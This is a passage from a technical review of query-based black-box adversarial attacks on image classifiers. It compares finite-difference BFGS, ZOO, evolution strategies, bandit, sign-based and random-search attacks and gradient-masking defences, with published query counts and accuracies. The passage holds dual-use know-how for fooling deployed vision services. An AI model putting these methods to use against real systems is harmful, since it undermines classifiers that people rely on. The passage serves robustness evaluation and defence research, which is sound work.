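| Xie and colleagues: lengthened BFGS steps | strongly convex | values and gradients | linear convergence to a noise-dependent region |
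| Shi and colleagues: adaptive lengthening | strongly convex | values and gradients | the same, without knowing μ |
| Hamaguchi and colleagues: regularised steps | nonconvex | values only | gradient of length ε within about 1/ε² iterations |

None of these results covers BFGS with noisy gradients on a nonconvex loss, which is the usual case for a black-box neural network. The closest guarantee is for the Powell-style methods of Chaudhry, Scheinberg and Sun, which tolerate noisy values on nonconvex functions but don't use BFGS. Hamaguchi and colleagues tested their method under conditions its theory doesn't cover, with noise in both values and gradients and with 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. It solved more of the CUTEst problems than existing quasi-Newton methods, so it may be worth trying on a classifier.

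### Kinks in the loss

These guarantees all assume the gradient changes gradually. Many networks use ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the rest of the network is linear, the network's logits are linear within each of many regions of the input space, with kinks where the regions meet and the slope jumps. The margin loss adds more kinks where the highest-scoring competing class changes and where the loss stops falling.

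Inside one linear region of the classifier, a margin on logits has no curvature. The BFGS curvature estimate then reflects only the distance term and the kinks the search crosses between regions.

Suppose BFGS is minimizing f(x) = x_1² + |x_2|, which has a kink at x_2 = 0, and a step takes x_2 from 0.01 to −0.01. The change in x_2 is s = −0.02, and the slope changes from 1 to −1, so y = −2. The entry of H for x_2, the inverse curvature, is then s/y = 0.01. The next step in x_2 is therefore 0.01, which lands on the kink. As the steps across the kink get shorter, this entry shrinks towards zero, while the entry for x_1 can stay near its normal size. BFGS therefore comes to move along the kink instead of jumping back and forth across it.

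Gebken notes that full BFGS works well on nonsmooth functions in practice, typically with linear convergence, but that very little has been proved. Nobody yet understands how BFGS converges even on x_1² + |x_2|. Gebken's own theorem covers a class of functions made of smooth pieces. If the search has a limit, and the inverse Hessian estimate H shrinks to zero only in the directions across the kinks, then the limit is a critical point, where some weighted average of the gradients of the adjoining pieces is zero. For |x| at 0, those gradients are −1 and 1, and their average is 0.

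A second theorem covers searches that start close to the global minimum. If the small eigenvalues of H stay small for long enough, the first m points of the search include exactly one on each of the function's m smooth pieces. Together, these points give the slopes on all sides of the minimum.

Both theorems depend on behaviour that Gebken observed but didn't prove. In one experiment, BFGS minimised ten random functions of ten variables, each the maximum of six smooth pieces. Five eigenvalues of H shrank towards zero and the sixth stayed away from it, as the theory assumes. Gebken used 500 significant digits because the spread of eigenvalues grows without limit and eventually becomes too large for ordinary arithmetic. A black-box search using seven digits will reach that point much sooner. A critical point can also be a peak, such as the top of −|x|, where the classifier may still give the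 original label.

L-BFGS should work less well, judging by its formulas. Ten stored pairs can represent only about ten directions across kinks, while a minimum of a ReLU network's loss may lie on many more kinks. The starting matrix γI can also make steps too short. In the example, crossing the kink gives γ = 0.01, which makes the next step 100 times shorter than with H = I in every direction that the stored pairs don't cover, including useful directions along the kink. Full BFGS is therefore the better choice for a digit picture if the network has ReLU units, since H takes only 2.5 megabytes.

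Finite differences smooth out a kink. The true slope of |x| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, but a central difference with probing step h gives a slope of x/h when x is within h of zero. With h = 0.01, the estimated slopes there match those of a narrow bowl with a curvature of 100. A larger h makes the bowl wider and easier for BFGS to handle, but also blurs any real detail smaller than h.

### Flat regions

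Rounding can leave the search no slope to follow when the classifier is very confident. In 32-bit format, the original class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads a single rival's by about 17. An untargeted search that uses only this probability then measures a gradient of zero. The rival's own probability stays above the smallest normal 32-bit number until its logit trails by about 87, so the margin loss still has a usable slope. If a two-class classifier reports its probabilities to two decimals, both stop changing once the lead reaches 5.3.

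If the classifier's output is flat around x0, BFGS started at x0 stops at once, because the distance term's gradient is also zero there. Starting from a different flat point doesn't help, because only the distance term has a gradient there, and following it leads straight back to x0.

A better starting point lies near the decision boundary, the border between inputs that receive different labels. To find one, the searcher takes any picture that the classifier assigns to the target class and runs a binary search along the line between it and x0. With ten queries, the searcher can locate a change of label to within a thousandth of the line's length. The two highest probabilities are nearly equal there, so neither is close to 1. BFGS can start from that point and still measure distance from x0.

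Estimating gradients from outputs works only if the service returns scores that change gradually. This rules out decision trees and label-only services, where most differences are exactly zero. When a probing step does cross a boundary, the estimated slope depends on the step size h, not on the classifier. For example, if h is 0.01 and the loss jumps by 1, the estimated slope is 100.

### Searching with labels alone

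Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, turn the label-only problem into one with a gradual output. They search over directions θ from the original input and minimise

D(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which x0 + λθ/‖θ‖ gets a different label.

D is the distance to the decision boundary in direction θ. A small change in θ usually changes D only a little, even though the label changes abruptly. In a targeted search, the label across the boundary must be the target. Once the search has found a good direction, the adversarial example is the point at distance D along it.

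In the two-number example, where the boundary is the line 2x_1 = x_2, the search over directions needs no probabilities. From (0, 1) in the direction (1, 0), the distance to the boundary is 0.5. Changing the direction to (1, 0.01) increases the distance to 0.5025, and lengthening it to (1.01, 0) leaves the distance at 0.5, so the estimated gradient is (0, 0.25). A full step against this gradient gives the direction (1, −0.25), where the distance is 0.458. The shortest possible distance is 0.447, in the direction (2, −1).

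Each value of D takes several queries. For a new direction, the search moves outwards in equal steps until the label changes, then bisects. For a direction close to a previous one, it starts from the previous distance and moves in or out by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two points, then bisects. If the distance is about 1 and the tolerance is 0.00001, this second case takes about 2 queries to bracket the boundary and 10 to bisect.

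The tolerance acts as the noise level ε_f, and here the searcher can choose it. Each extra query halves the error, so reaching 6 × 10⁻⁸, the rounding error of a 32-bit output, takes only about eight more. This makes D suitable for BFGS in principle, but a forward-difference gradient for a digit picture needs 785 distances, or about 9,400 queries at 12 each. Cheng and colleagues instead average 20 random directions, which takes about 250 queries at the same rate, and use a backtracking line search. They say that any zeroth-order optimiser could minimise D, but they didn't test BFGS.

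The results for untargeted attacks are averages over 100 images for each neural network. The last column shows results for Carlini and Wagner's attack with true gradients.

| Classifier | Queries, short run | Euclidean change | Queries, long run | Euclidean change | With true gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, neural network | 22,940 | 1.19 | 126,486 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, neural network | 40,941 | 0.205 | 133,662 | 0.145 | 0.101 |
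| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 71,100 | 6.98 | 237,342 | 3.11 | 1.94 |
| Digits, boosted decision trees | 5,125 | 0.61 | 32,230 | 0.55 | – |

The attack succeeded on every image tested with the neural networks, but the search starts from a direction that already leads to a wrong label, so the size of the change is a better measure than the success rate. Using only labels, the attack found changes on digits that were within 2% of the size of those found with true gradients. On ImageNet, the change was still 60% larger after 237,342 queries.

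Cheng and colleagues prove that, if D is smooth and distances are measured accurately enough, their random-direction search needs on the order of n/δ² iterations to reduce the gradient's typical length to δ. If D has kinks but its slope stays bounded, the order rises to n²/δ³. This weaker bound is the relevant one for decision trees, whose boundaries consist of flat faces that meet at corners. Neither bound covers the jumps in D that can occur where a ray only just misses a bulge in the boundary. A finite difference taken across such a jump is as meaningless as one taken across a change of label.

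## Do other query-based methods need fewer queries?

Other methods need far fewer queries on large pictures. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues made the image classifier Inception v3 give randomly chosen wrong answers with a median of 11,550 queries per picture. A single forward-difference gradient for that classifier takes 268,204 queries. Such methods save queries by moving after a very rough gradient estimate, which BFGS can't do because it subtracts each gradient from the next. Part of the saving also comes from solving an easier problem, since most of these attacks accept any change below a fixed limit, while the searches described so far look for the smallest change.

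### ZOO: 128 pixel values at a time

ZOO (Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses Carlini and Wagner's objective, with the margin loss on log-probabilities. It picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates the slope of the objective for each by central differences, changes only those values and then picks again. Each iteration takes 256 queries, whatever the size of the picture.

The same probes also provide curvature:

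f_ii ≈ [f(x + h·e_i) − 2f(x) + f(x − h·e_i)] / h².

The second derivatives take one extra query per iteration, because the only new value they need is f(x), which is the same for all 128 pixel values. They form the diagonal of the Hessian, which, unlike the BFGS matrix, has no information about how pixels interact.

ZOO's Newton variant divides each slope by the corresponding second derivative, or uses the slope alone if the second derivative isn't positive. In the two-number example, the slopes at the start are −1.462 and 0.731, and the second derivatives are 1.79 and 4.20. A full Newton step for both numbers leads to (0.818, 0.826), where the loss is 0.025 above its minimum. This takes six queries, including one to check the new point. With BFGS, the loss was still 0.159 above the minimum after seven queries, because BFGS started with no information about curvature.

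ZOO's other variant uses Adam and ignores the second derivatives. For each pixel value, Adam keeps a running average of the slopes and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Chen and colleagues found that Adam usually worked better. The two variants had almost the same success rates, between 96.8% and 100%, but Adam was faster and made smaller changes.

| Test | Adam: Euclidean change | Adam: minutes | Newton: Euclidean change | Newton: minutes | Change with true gradients |
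|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, untargeted | 1.50 | 1.38 | 1.52 | 2.75 | 1.48 |
| Digits, targeted | 1.99 | 1.62 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.20 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 4.41 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.40 | 3.95 | 0.54 | 4.40 | 0.38 |

Rounding may explain much of the difference. ZOO used h = 0.0001, and an error of ε_f in each value can change the second-derivative estimate by up to 4ε_f/h². For 32-bit outputs this is about 24, so the Newton variant may often have divided by rounding noise. Rounding changed the slope estimates by at most about 0.0006. If third derivatives are about 1, using h = 0.01 would have made both estimates more accurate. The test is therefore weak evidence of how useful accurate second derivatives would be.

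ZOO didn't save queries on digits. For each value of c, it ran for up to 3,000 iterations, or 768,000 queries, enough for about 490 complete central-difference gradients. It could stop early if the loss stalled, but the 50-iteration BFGS run budgeted earlier took only 39,300 queries.

For Inception v3, Chen and colleagues searched over a 32 × 32 colour pattern and enlarged it to fit the picture. Within 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, this made the model mislabel 88.9% of 150 pictures. The average change was 1.20, compared with 0.37 using true gradients.

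A targeted search was much harder. Chen and colleagues chose a picture of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed, and searched for a version that the classifier would label a grand piano. The search started with 3,072 variables and increased to 49,152 in two stages. It first succeeded after 15,227 iterations, or 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual increase, it did not succeed within its limit of 20,000 iterations. Choosing pixels near those that had already changed most made the search succeed about 2,200 iterations sooner.

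### Natural evolution strategies

Ilyas and colleagues estimated each gradient from only 50 queries, using random Gaussian directions in opposite pairs. They then moved every pixel value by the same amount, using only the sign of its estimated slope, and clipped the result to within 0.05 of the original value. On 1,000 pictures with random target classes, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time and used a median of 11,550 queries, equivalent to 231 gradient estimates.

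Those estimates were extremely rough. With N random directions in n dimensions, an estimate's cosine similarity to the true gradient is typically about √(N/n) when N is much smaller than n. For 25 pairs and 268,203 pixel values, that is about 0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The attack still works because the small useful part of each step adds up, while the random errors largely cancel.

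The limit of 0.05 also allows a Euclidean change of up to 25.9 if every pixel value changes by the full amount, which is over 20 times ZOO's average. Ilyas and colleagues said their attack needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks, but they did not compare it directly with ZOO because the distance measures differed.

The attack can also be adapted to services that return less information. If a service lists only its top classes, the search starts from a picture of the target class, so the target's score is available from the start. The search then gradually reduces the allowed distance from the original picture while keeping the target on the list. When the service returned only the top class and its score, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries. The same approach made Google Cloud Vision label a picture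 of skiers as a dog, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value. BFGS could use this starting point too, provided its line search rejected steps that removed the target from the list.

When the classifier returns only labels, the attack adds random noise to the picture 50 times and uses the target's average rank as a score. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures, but the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million.

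### Reusing the previous gradient

Natural evolution strategies discard each gradient estimate after one step. *Prior Convictions* found that this wastes information, because the true gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The paper's bandit attack therefore keeps a running gradient estimate v and improves it with two queries at a time.

The attack keeps a search direction v. It draws a random direction u and compares the loss after small steps along v + δu and v − δu, where δ is a small constant. It then shifts v towards the better of the two, in proportion to the difference in loss, and moves the picture along v. A second version keeps one value for each colour in each square tile.

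The tests were untargeted attacks on Inception v3, using 10,000 images and at most 10,000 queries per image. The means below include only successful attacks.

| Method | Success, limit on largest change | Mean queries | Success, limit on Euclidean change | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution strategies | 77.8% | 1,735 | 65.6% | 2,938 |
| Bandit | 88.4% | 1,781 | 69.6% | 2,690 |
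| Bandit with tiles | 95.4% | 1,117 | 84.5% | 1,858 |

These means understate the improvement, since a better attack also succeeds on harder pictures, which take more queries. On the pictures where natural evolution strategies succeeded within the limit on the largest change, the plain bandit attack averaged 1,214 queries and the tiled version 703. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, natural evolution strategies average about 4,600 queries per success and the tiled bandit attack about 1,600.

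The similarity between successive gradients helps the bandit attack but makes BFGS more sensitive to errors, because BFGS uses their difference, y. If two equally long gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.9, y is only about 45% as long as either gradient. If the gradient estimates have unrelated errors of 10% each, the error in y is typically about 32% of its length.

### Estimating only the signs

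If the only limit is on how much each pixel value can change, the best step on a linear function moves every value to its limit, so only the sign of each slope matters, not its size. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) uses this in an attack called SignHunter.

SignHunter starts with a random sign for every pixel value and measures the loss after a step in that direction. It flips all the signs, then the first half, the second half, each quarter and so on, keeping a flip only if it improves the loss. In the two-number example, a start of (+, +) leads to the correct signs, (+, −), after four queries, while forward differences need only three. SignHunter needs fewer queries than forward differences when one query corrects many signs at once.

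A complete SignHunter pass over a digit picture takes up to 2,047 flips, more than the 785 queries for a forward-difference gradient. But the attack can usually stop much earlier, and it needed 12 queries on average to fool a standard digit classifier. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report that, across tests on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with at most 10,000 queries per attempt, it failed 3.8 times less often than the leading earlier attacks combined and used 2.5 times fewer queries.

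Knowing the signs of only some slopes is often enough to fool a classifier. A single step succeeded about 70% of the time when it used the correct signs for the 30% of pixel values with the largest slopes and random signs for the rest. BFGS can't work from signs alone because it estimates curvature from changes in the slopes, and a sign changes only when its slope crosses zero.

### Random search

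Random search proposes a random change, tests it with one query and keeps it if the loss falls, so it doesn't need to estimate a gradient. Square Attack, one of the attacks the BOBYQA study used for comparison, does this by changing the pixels in a randomly placed square, and it uses smaller squares as the search goes on.

Squares suit images for the same reason tiles do. If the slopes in a square are similar, their effects on the loss add up, whereas the effects of scattered pixels tend to cancel. The combined effect of 100 pixels with equal slopes is 100 times that of one pixel, compared with typically 10 times if the slopes have random signs.

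Random search also works well with coarse outputs. It never divides a small difference by h, so noise matters only when it changes which of two losses is lower. Changing a large square of pixels may shift a probability by several hundredths even when rounding hides the effect of changing a single pixel. The same comparison also works on decision trees.

### Does curvature pay for itself?

BFGS with finite differences needs no extra queries to estimate curvature, but it needs accurate gradients. In *A Unified Zeroth-Order Optimization Framework via Oblivious Randomized Sketching*, Ye, Chang and Chen (2025) note that quasi-Newton methods work well with coordinate differences but have trouble with random-direction estimates. They describe closing this gap as an open question.

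Their analysis also helps to show how much curvature could save with random directions. For a convex quadratic with Hessian A and smallest curvature μ, the number of queries grows roughly like

(trace of A / μ) · log(1/ε),

where ε is the desired accuracy and the trace is the sum of the curvatures. The older bound replaces the trace with n times the largest curvature.

Suppose a function has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a digit image, with a curvature of 100 in ten directions and 1 in the other 774. The trace divided by μ is then 1,774, while the corresponding figure in the older bound is 78,400. A searcher who knew the Hessian exactly could rescale the inputs to make every curvature 1, which would reduce the 1,774 to 784. Knowing the curvature therefore saves a factor of only 2.3 here. With exact gradients, it could save a factor of up to about 100, the ratio of the largest curvature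 to the smallest.

In general, knowing the Hessian could reduce the number of queries needed with random directions by a factor equal to the average curvature divided by the smallest. If the curvatures were spread evenly from 1 to 100, this factor would be about 50. Learning the Hessian also takes queries, so the net reduction is smaller. Ye and colleagues extend their method to use an approximate Hessian and estimate its trace to set the step length.

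### ZoVH: iterations or queries?

Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the use of curvature on a classifier in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*. Their method, ZoVH, estimates both the gradient and the Hessian from the same random queries. They compared it with HiZOO, which estimates only the Hessian's diagonal. An earlier Hessian-aware method, ZOHA, is a special case of HiZOO, and its developers applied it to adversarial attacks.

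For each random direction u, ZoVH computes

[f(x + hu) − b] / h² · uuᵀ,

where b is the average of the returned values, and then averages these matrices over the directions. It adds a multiple of the identity before inverting the result. It also reuses values from recent iterations. With three new queries per iteration and a history of four iterations, each step uses 12 values.

Each method was used to attack a two-layer network that classifies digits. The iteration counts are the number of iterations until the first success, averaged over ten runs. According to the settings, every method uses three queries per iteration, so the last column is the iteration count multiplied by three.

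| Method | Uses curvature | Reuses old queries | Iterations | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random directions | no | no | 1,629 | 4,887 |
| HiZOO | yes | no | 1,045 | 3,135 |
| ZoAR | no | yes | 538 | 1,614 |
| ZoVH, no history | yes | no | 536 | 1,608 |
| ZoVH, four iterations | yes | yes | 403 | 1,209 |

The fourfold reduction in iterations is therefore also a fourfold reduction in queries, but curvature accounts for little of it. ZoAR, which uses the same averaging and reuse as ZoVH but no curvature, is three times as fast as plain random directions. Adding curvature saves another 25%, but the size of this saving is uncertain because the reported ranges overlap (538 ± 113 for ZoAR and 403 ± 76 for ZoVH).

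Subtracting the average b instead of f(x) probably explains much of the rest. Qiu and colleagues found that this change produced most of the gain in a separate test on artificial functions. On a function that curves upwards, random steps of the same length tend to raise the loss by a similar amount. Subtracting the average removes most of this shared increase, whereas subtracting f(x) leaves it in every term of the gradient estimate, where it multiplies a random direction and adds noise.

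HiZOO uses three queries per iteration and MeZO, which ignores curvature, uses two, so HiZOO gets fewer iterations from the same number of queries. Qiu and colleagues also used these methods to fine-tune the language model OPT-13B, with 10,000 queries for each method. That allowed 5,000 iterations of MeZO but only 3,333 of HiZOO. Average accuracy over five tasks was 72.87% for MeZO, 67.65% for HiZOO and 74.58% for ZoVH without reuse. HiZOO's low score doesn't show that using curvature is harmful, because the setting that kept HiZOO stable may also have left its curvature estimates with almost no effect.

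### Noise in an estimated Hessian

Ji, Li and Song (2026), in *A Formal Kinetic Theory for Zeroth-Order Newton Dynamics*, explain why estimating a full Hessian from random directions can fail. A natural estimate measures the second difference along a random Gaussian direction u and multiplies it by uuᵀ. On a quadratic with Hessian H, the average of this estimate isn't H but

2H + (trace of H)·I.

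For a function of a 784-pixel digit image with an average curvature of 1, the second term adds 784 to the curvature in every direction. This hides most of the differences in curvature between directions, which a Newton step uses. Multiplying by (uuᵀ − I)/2 instead makes the estimate correct on average.

The corrected estimate still varies enormously. Suppose a quadratic has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a digit image, and a curvature of 1 in every direction. Its Hessian has a Frobenius norm of 28, but a single estimate of that Hessian has a norm of about 307,000. Even without noise, reducing the error to 28 would require averaging over about 120 million directions, whereas 308,505 well-chosen queries would determine the quadratic exactly.

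Ji and colleagues show that random noise in the returned values also adds a squared error proportional to n(n + 1)/h⁴, so halving h multiplies that error by 16. Inverting the matrix then magnifies errors most in flat directions. Adding λI limits this, but a large λ also suppresses the differences in curvature.

In their experiments on a low-dimensional quadratic with very unequal curvatures, a Newton method that used 128 directions for each Hessian did best for a fixed number of queries. On the noisy Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a curved valley, the median result was 0.059 for the corrected Newton method, 3.550 for gradient descent and 4.116 for the uncorrected version, where lower is better. But the full Newton method didn't always do best as the dimension and the spread of curvatures grew. These results support estimating a full Hessian for small inputs, but not for whole images.

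### Curvature from the other classes' scores

When a classifier returns every class's probability, its outputs contain curvature information that none of the methods above use. The queries for one class's slopes also give the slopes for all the others. If v_i is the estimated gradient of log p_i, these slopes combine into the Fisher information matrix:

F = Σ_i p_i · v_i v_iᵀ.

Natural gradient methods multiply the gradient by the inverse of this matrix, usually after adding a multiple of the identity to it. If the logits are linear near x, F equals the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss. This holds within each linear region of a ReLU network whose other layers are linear.

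The logit difference in the two-number example is linear everywhere, so F is exact. Adding the penalty's known curvature and taking one Newton step leads to (0.797, 0.900), where the loss is 0.005 above the minimum. This takes six queries, the same as the step that used only the diagonal.

For ten digit classes, F provides curvature in at most nine directions, but the distance term in the objective provides it in all the others. With finite differences, using F looks like a promising alternative to BFGS for cross-entropy, since it provides curvature from the first step. Estimating the v_i from random directions would give them the same large errors as any other gradient estimated that way, so F would be unreliable too.

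### Attacking a substitute model

The other main approach is to run the search on a substitute model with true gradients. This can take few queries or none, but the result often fails to transfer to the target. Chen and colleagues trained substitutes with the same design as their targets, which should have helped. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the substitutes transferred to the digit classifier in 33.3% of untargeted and 26.7% of targeted cases, while ZOO with Adam succeeded in 100% and 98.9%. On CIFAR-10, the transfer rates were 25.3% and 5.3%. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai that used several substitutes and no queries to the target; 18% of its targeted examples transferred. *Prior Convictions* notes that substitutes generally need more queries overall than gradient estimation, but become more attractive when there are many inputs to attack, because one substitute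 can be reused for all of them. An input that fails to transfer may still be a useful starting point for a query-based search.

### The methods side by side

The ratings below for noise and input size are judgements based on how each method uses the returned values and on the tests above. The query counts are the numbers the researchers used, where they reported them.

| Method | Queries per step | Use of curvature | Tolerance of noise | Suitable input size |
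|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-difference BFGS | n + 1 or more | full matrix, no extra queries | low | tens to hundreds of numbers |
| ZOO with Adam | 256 | none | moderate | up to a few thousand |
| ZOO with Newton steps | 257 | diagonal only | low | up to a few thousand |
| Natural evolution strategies | 50 | none | moderate | hundreds of thousands |
| Bandit attack | 2 | none, but reuses the last gradient | moderate | hundreds of thousands |
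| SignHunter | 1 per flip | none | fairly high | hundreds of thousands |
| Random search | 1 | none | high | hundreds of thousands |
| ZoVH | 3 | a few random directions | moderate | hundreds to thousands |
| Full zeroth-order Newton | often hundreds | full matrix | low | tens |
| Natural gradient with finite differences | n + 1 or more | from all classes' scores, no extra queries | low | tens to hundreds |

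## What does a failed search say about a classifier's robustness?

A failed search is only weak evidence that a classifier is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. A BFGS run with estimated gradients can fail because of coarse outputs, a badly chosen probing step or too few queries, even if a tiny change to the input would fool the classifier. A successful search is stronger evidence, since it proves that a change of the size it found can alter the label.

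### Upper bounds and certificates

Rauber and colleagues measure robustness by the size of the smallest change that fools the classifier, averaged over many inputs. Finding the true minimum is nearly impossible in practice, so they recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change any of them finds, which is an upper bound on the minimum.

In the two-number example, BFGS ended 0.71 from the start, at a point where the classifier picks the target class, so the smallest harmful change is at most 0.71. The run with the stronger penalty ended with the label unchanged, so it gives no bound on the smallest harmful change.

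A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label, which gives a lower bound on the smallest change that can. In the example, the logit difference 2x_1 − x_2 starts at −1 and can change by at most √5 ≈ 2.236 per unit of distance, so no change shorter than 1/2.236 ≈ 0.447 can bring it to zero. In general, if the top class's logit exceeds a rival's by m, and the gradient of that difference never has length greater than L, then no change shorter than m/L can make the rival's logit larger.

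Someone who has a neural network's weights can bound L over a whole region, although the bound may be very loose. Queries alone can't bound it, because the classifier could change sharply at a point that nobody has queried. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes training methods that produce networks with provable guarantees. These methods replace the search for the worst input with an easier problem that a computer can solve exactly, and train the network so that the answers to the two problems stay close.

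An estimate of L doesn't certify robustness, because the estimate can be too low. The CLEVER method estimates L from gradients at randomly sampled points. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) gives the counterexample of a network that first rounds every input number up to a multiple of 1/255. The network is nearly as easy to fool as it was without rounding, but almost every sampled gradient is zero, so CLEVER rates it as highly robust. CLEVER's developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they use logits, which avoids the flat parts of the softmax, but they accepted that rounding the input remained a concern.

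### Gradient masking

Goodfellow's counterexample is a case of gradient masking, in which a model still makes errors but its gradients no longer help an attack find them. The gradients may be too small or too noisy, or they may point the wrong way. The Hessian may also be badly conditioned, which is a particular problem for BFGS.

Multiplying the two-number classifier's logits by 50 changes no labels, so the nearest label change is still 0.447 away. But the original class's logit now leads by 50 at the starting point, so its 32-bit probability rounds to 1 there and at nearby points. A search that uses only this probability estimates a gradient of zero and stops immediately. A search that uses the margin between log-probabilities still works, because the margin's gradient points in the same direction as before and is 50 times as large.

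Defensive distillation, a training method that makes gradients vanish numerically, has a similar effect. In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019), ZOO still succeeded at least 99% of the time against classifiers trained this way. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in classifiers that read marks on ballots. These classifiers often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, and a modified loss function overcame the problem.

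### How many defences relied on it

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks but had no formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples, and the researchers could not reduce their robustness below the claimed level.

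A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning sign of masking. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a worse result means the gradients are misleading the attack. One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its developers' white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different model. An attack designed for the encoding reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the result for adversarial training alone.

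Someone limited to queries can't make this comparison, but three of the other warning signs need no gradients:

- Random sampling near the input finds adversarial examples that the search missed.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.
- The search still fails on some inputs when changes can be of any size.

Finite-difference BFGS is a poor check for masking because it can fail for the same reasons as back-propagation. *Square Attack* (2019) makes this point about finite-difference attacks in general and argues for attacks based on different principles. Finite-difference attacks can still help if their probing steps are long enough to cross the masked region. Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation, averaged over many random directions, against PixelDefend, which tries to remove adversarial changes before classifying a picture. PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10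 fell from 75% in the original type of evaluation to below 10%. The accuracy of a denoising defence for ImageNet fell from 75% to 0%.

The same check can support a defence. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), simultaneous perturbation left a classifier with 64.9% accuracy, and a white-box attack left it with 61.1%. The two attacks also reached similar losses on most pictures, which is evidence against gradient masking.

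Recent evaluations still find the problem. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct images before classifying them. One did well against attacks that used gradients through the compression step but failed against black-box attacks. Others, designed to produce realistic reconstructions, lost little accuracy under any of the adapted attacks. The review *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that no single procedure yet detects masking in every kind of system. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found the same mistake in tests of defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing training data. Simple changes to the attack recovered much more private information.

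### Rounded and noisy scores

Rounding probabilities to two decimals can make a finite-difference gradient zero, as the earlier example showed, but it doesn't move the decision boundary. Withholding scores doesn't move the boundary either, and may not make attacks harder. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, compared targeted attacks on a service that returns only the top class and its score. With up to 100,000 queries, an attack that ignored the score mostly outperformed attacks that used it.

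Noise added to the scores corrupts the estimated gradients and the secant pairs that BFGS builds from them. Khan and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each probability and attacked 100 ImageNet pictures with natural evolution strategies. The attack succeeded every time without noise, 73% of the time with a noise variance of 0.0001, and 2% of the time with a variance of 0.01.

ZOO failed at even lower noise levels, and averaging up to 100 answers per query didn't help. The short probing step probably explains much of this failure. Noise with a variance of 10⁻⁶ has a standard deviation of 0.001, so a central difference of p with ZOO's step of 0.0001 has a typical error of 7. The true slope of p with respect to x_1 in the two-number example is only 0.39. Averaging 100 answers reduces the error to 0.7, but lengthening the step to 0.1 reduces it to 0.007 without any averaging. Khan and colleagues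 describe using more averaging and more iterations, but not a longer step. White-box attacks with averaging still succeeded, so the adversarial examples still existed.

Noise also affects ordinary users. If the top class leads a rival by δ and each probability has noise of standard deviation σ, the rival overtakes it with probability

Φ(−δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a variance of 0.01 and a lead of 0.2, this is about 8%. Khan and colleagues' formula divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation and gives practically zero. They measured no loss of accuracy at a variance of 0.0001, but that is the level at which natural evolution strategies still succeeded 73% of the time.

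Adding noise to the input involves a similar compromise. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) explains that the noise must be large enough to disturb gradient estimates but small enough to leave predictions mostly unchanged.

### Scores altered on purpose

Some defences change the scores without changing the label. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) introduced one called AAA. Its linear version divides the top class's lead into intervals, for example of length 6, and reverses the slope within each, so a true lead of 5 appears as 1 and a true lead of 4 appears as 2. Reducing the true lead within an interval therefore increases the reported lead, and BFGS would head away from the decision boundary.

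In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tested AAA with Square Attack and three modified versions of it. One modified version switches between lowering and raising the reported loss whenever it stops making progress. Another uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate. They also tested their own defence, which breaks the reported loss into many short rising and falling pieces. The table shows the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier on 1,000 pictures, with at most 2,500 queries each.

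| Search | No defence | Input noise | AAA, linear | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 95.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary Square Attack | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Switching direction | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

AAA looked like the strongest defence until the attack switched direction. Fu and colleagues treat 60.9% accuracy as their own defence's worst case, but the simulated annealing attack left 58.1% accuracy even with no defence, whereas ordinary Square Attack left 1.6%. The 60.9% may therefore reflect the attack's weakness more than the defence's strength. Fu and colleagues also note that their defence has no effect on label-only attacks, because it doesn't move the decision boundary.

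### Query limits and the case for raising the cost

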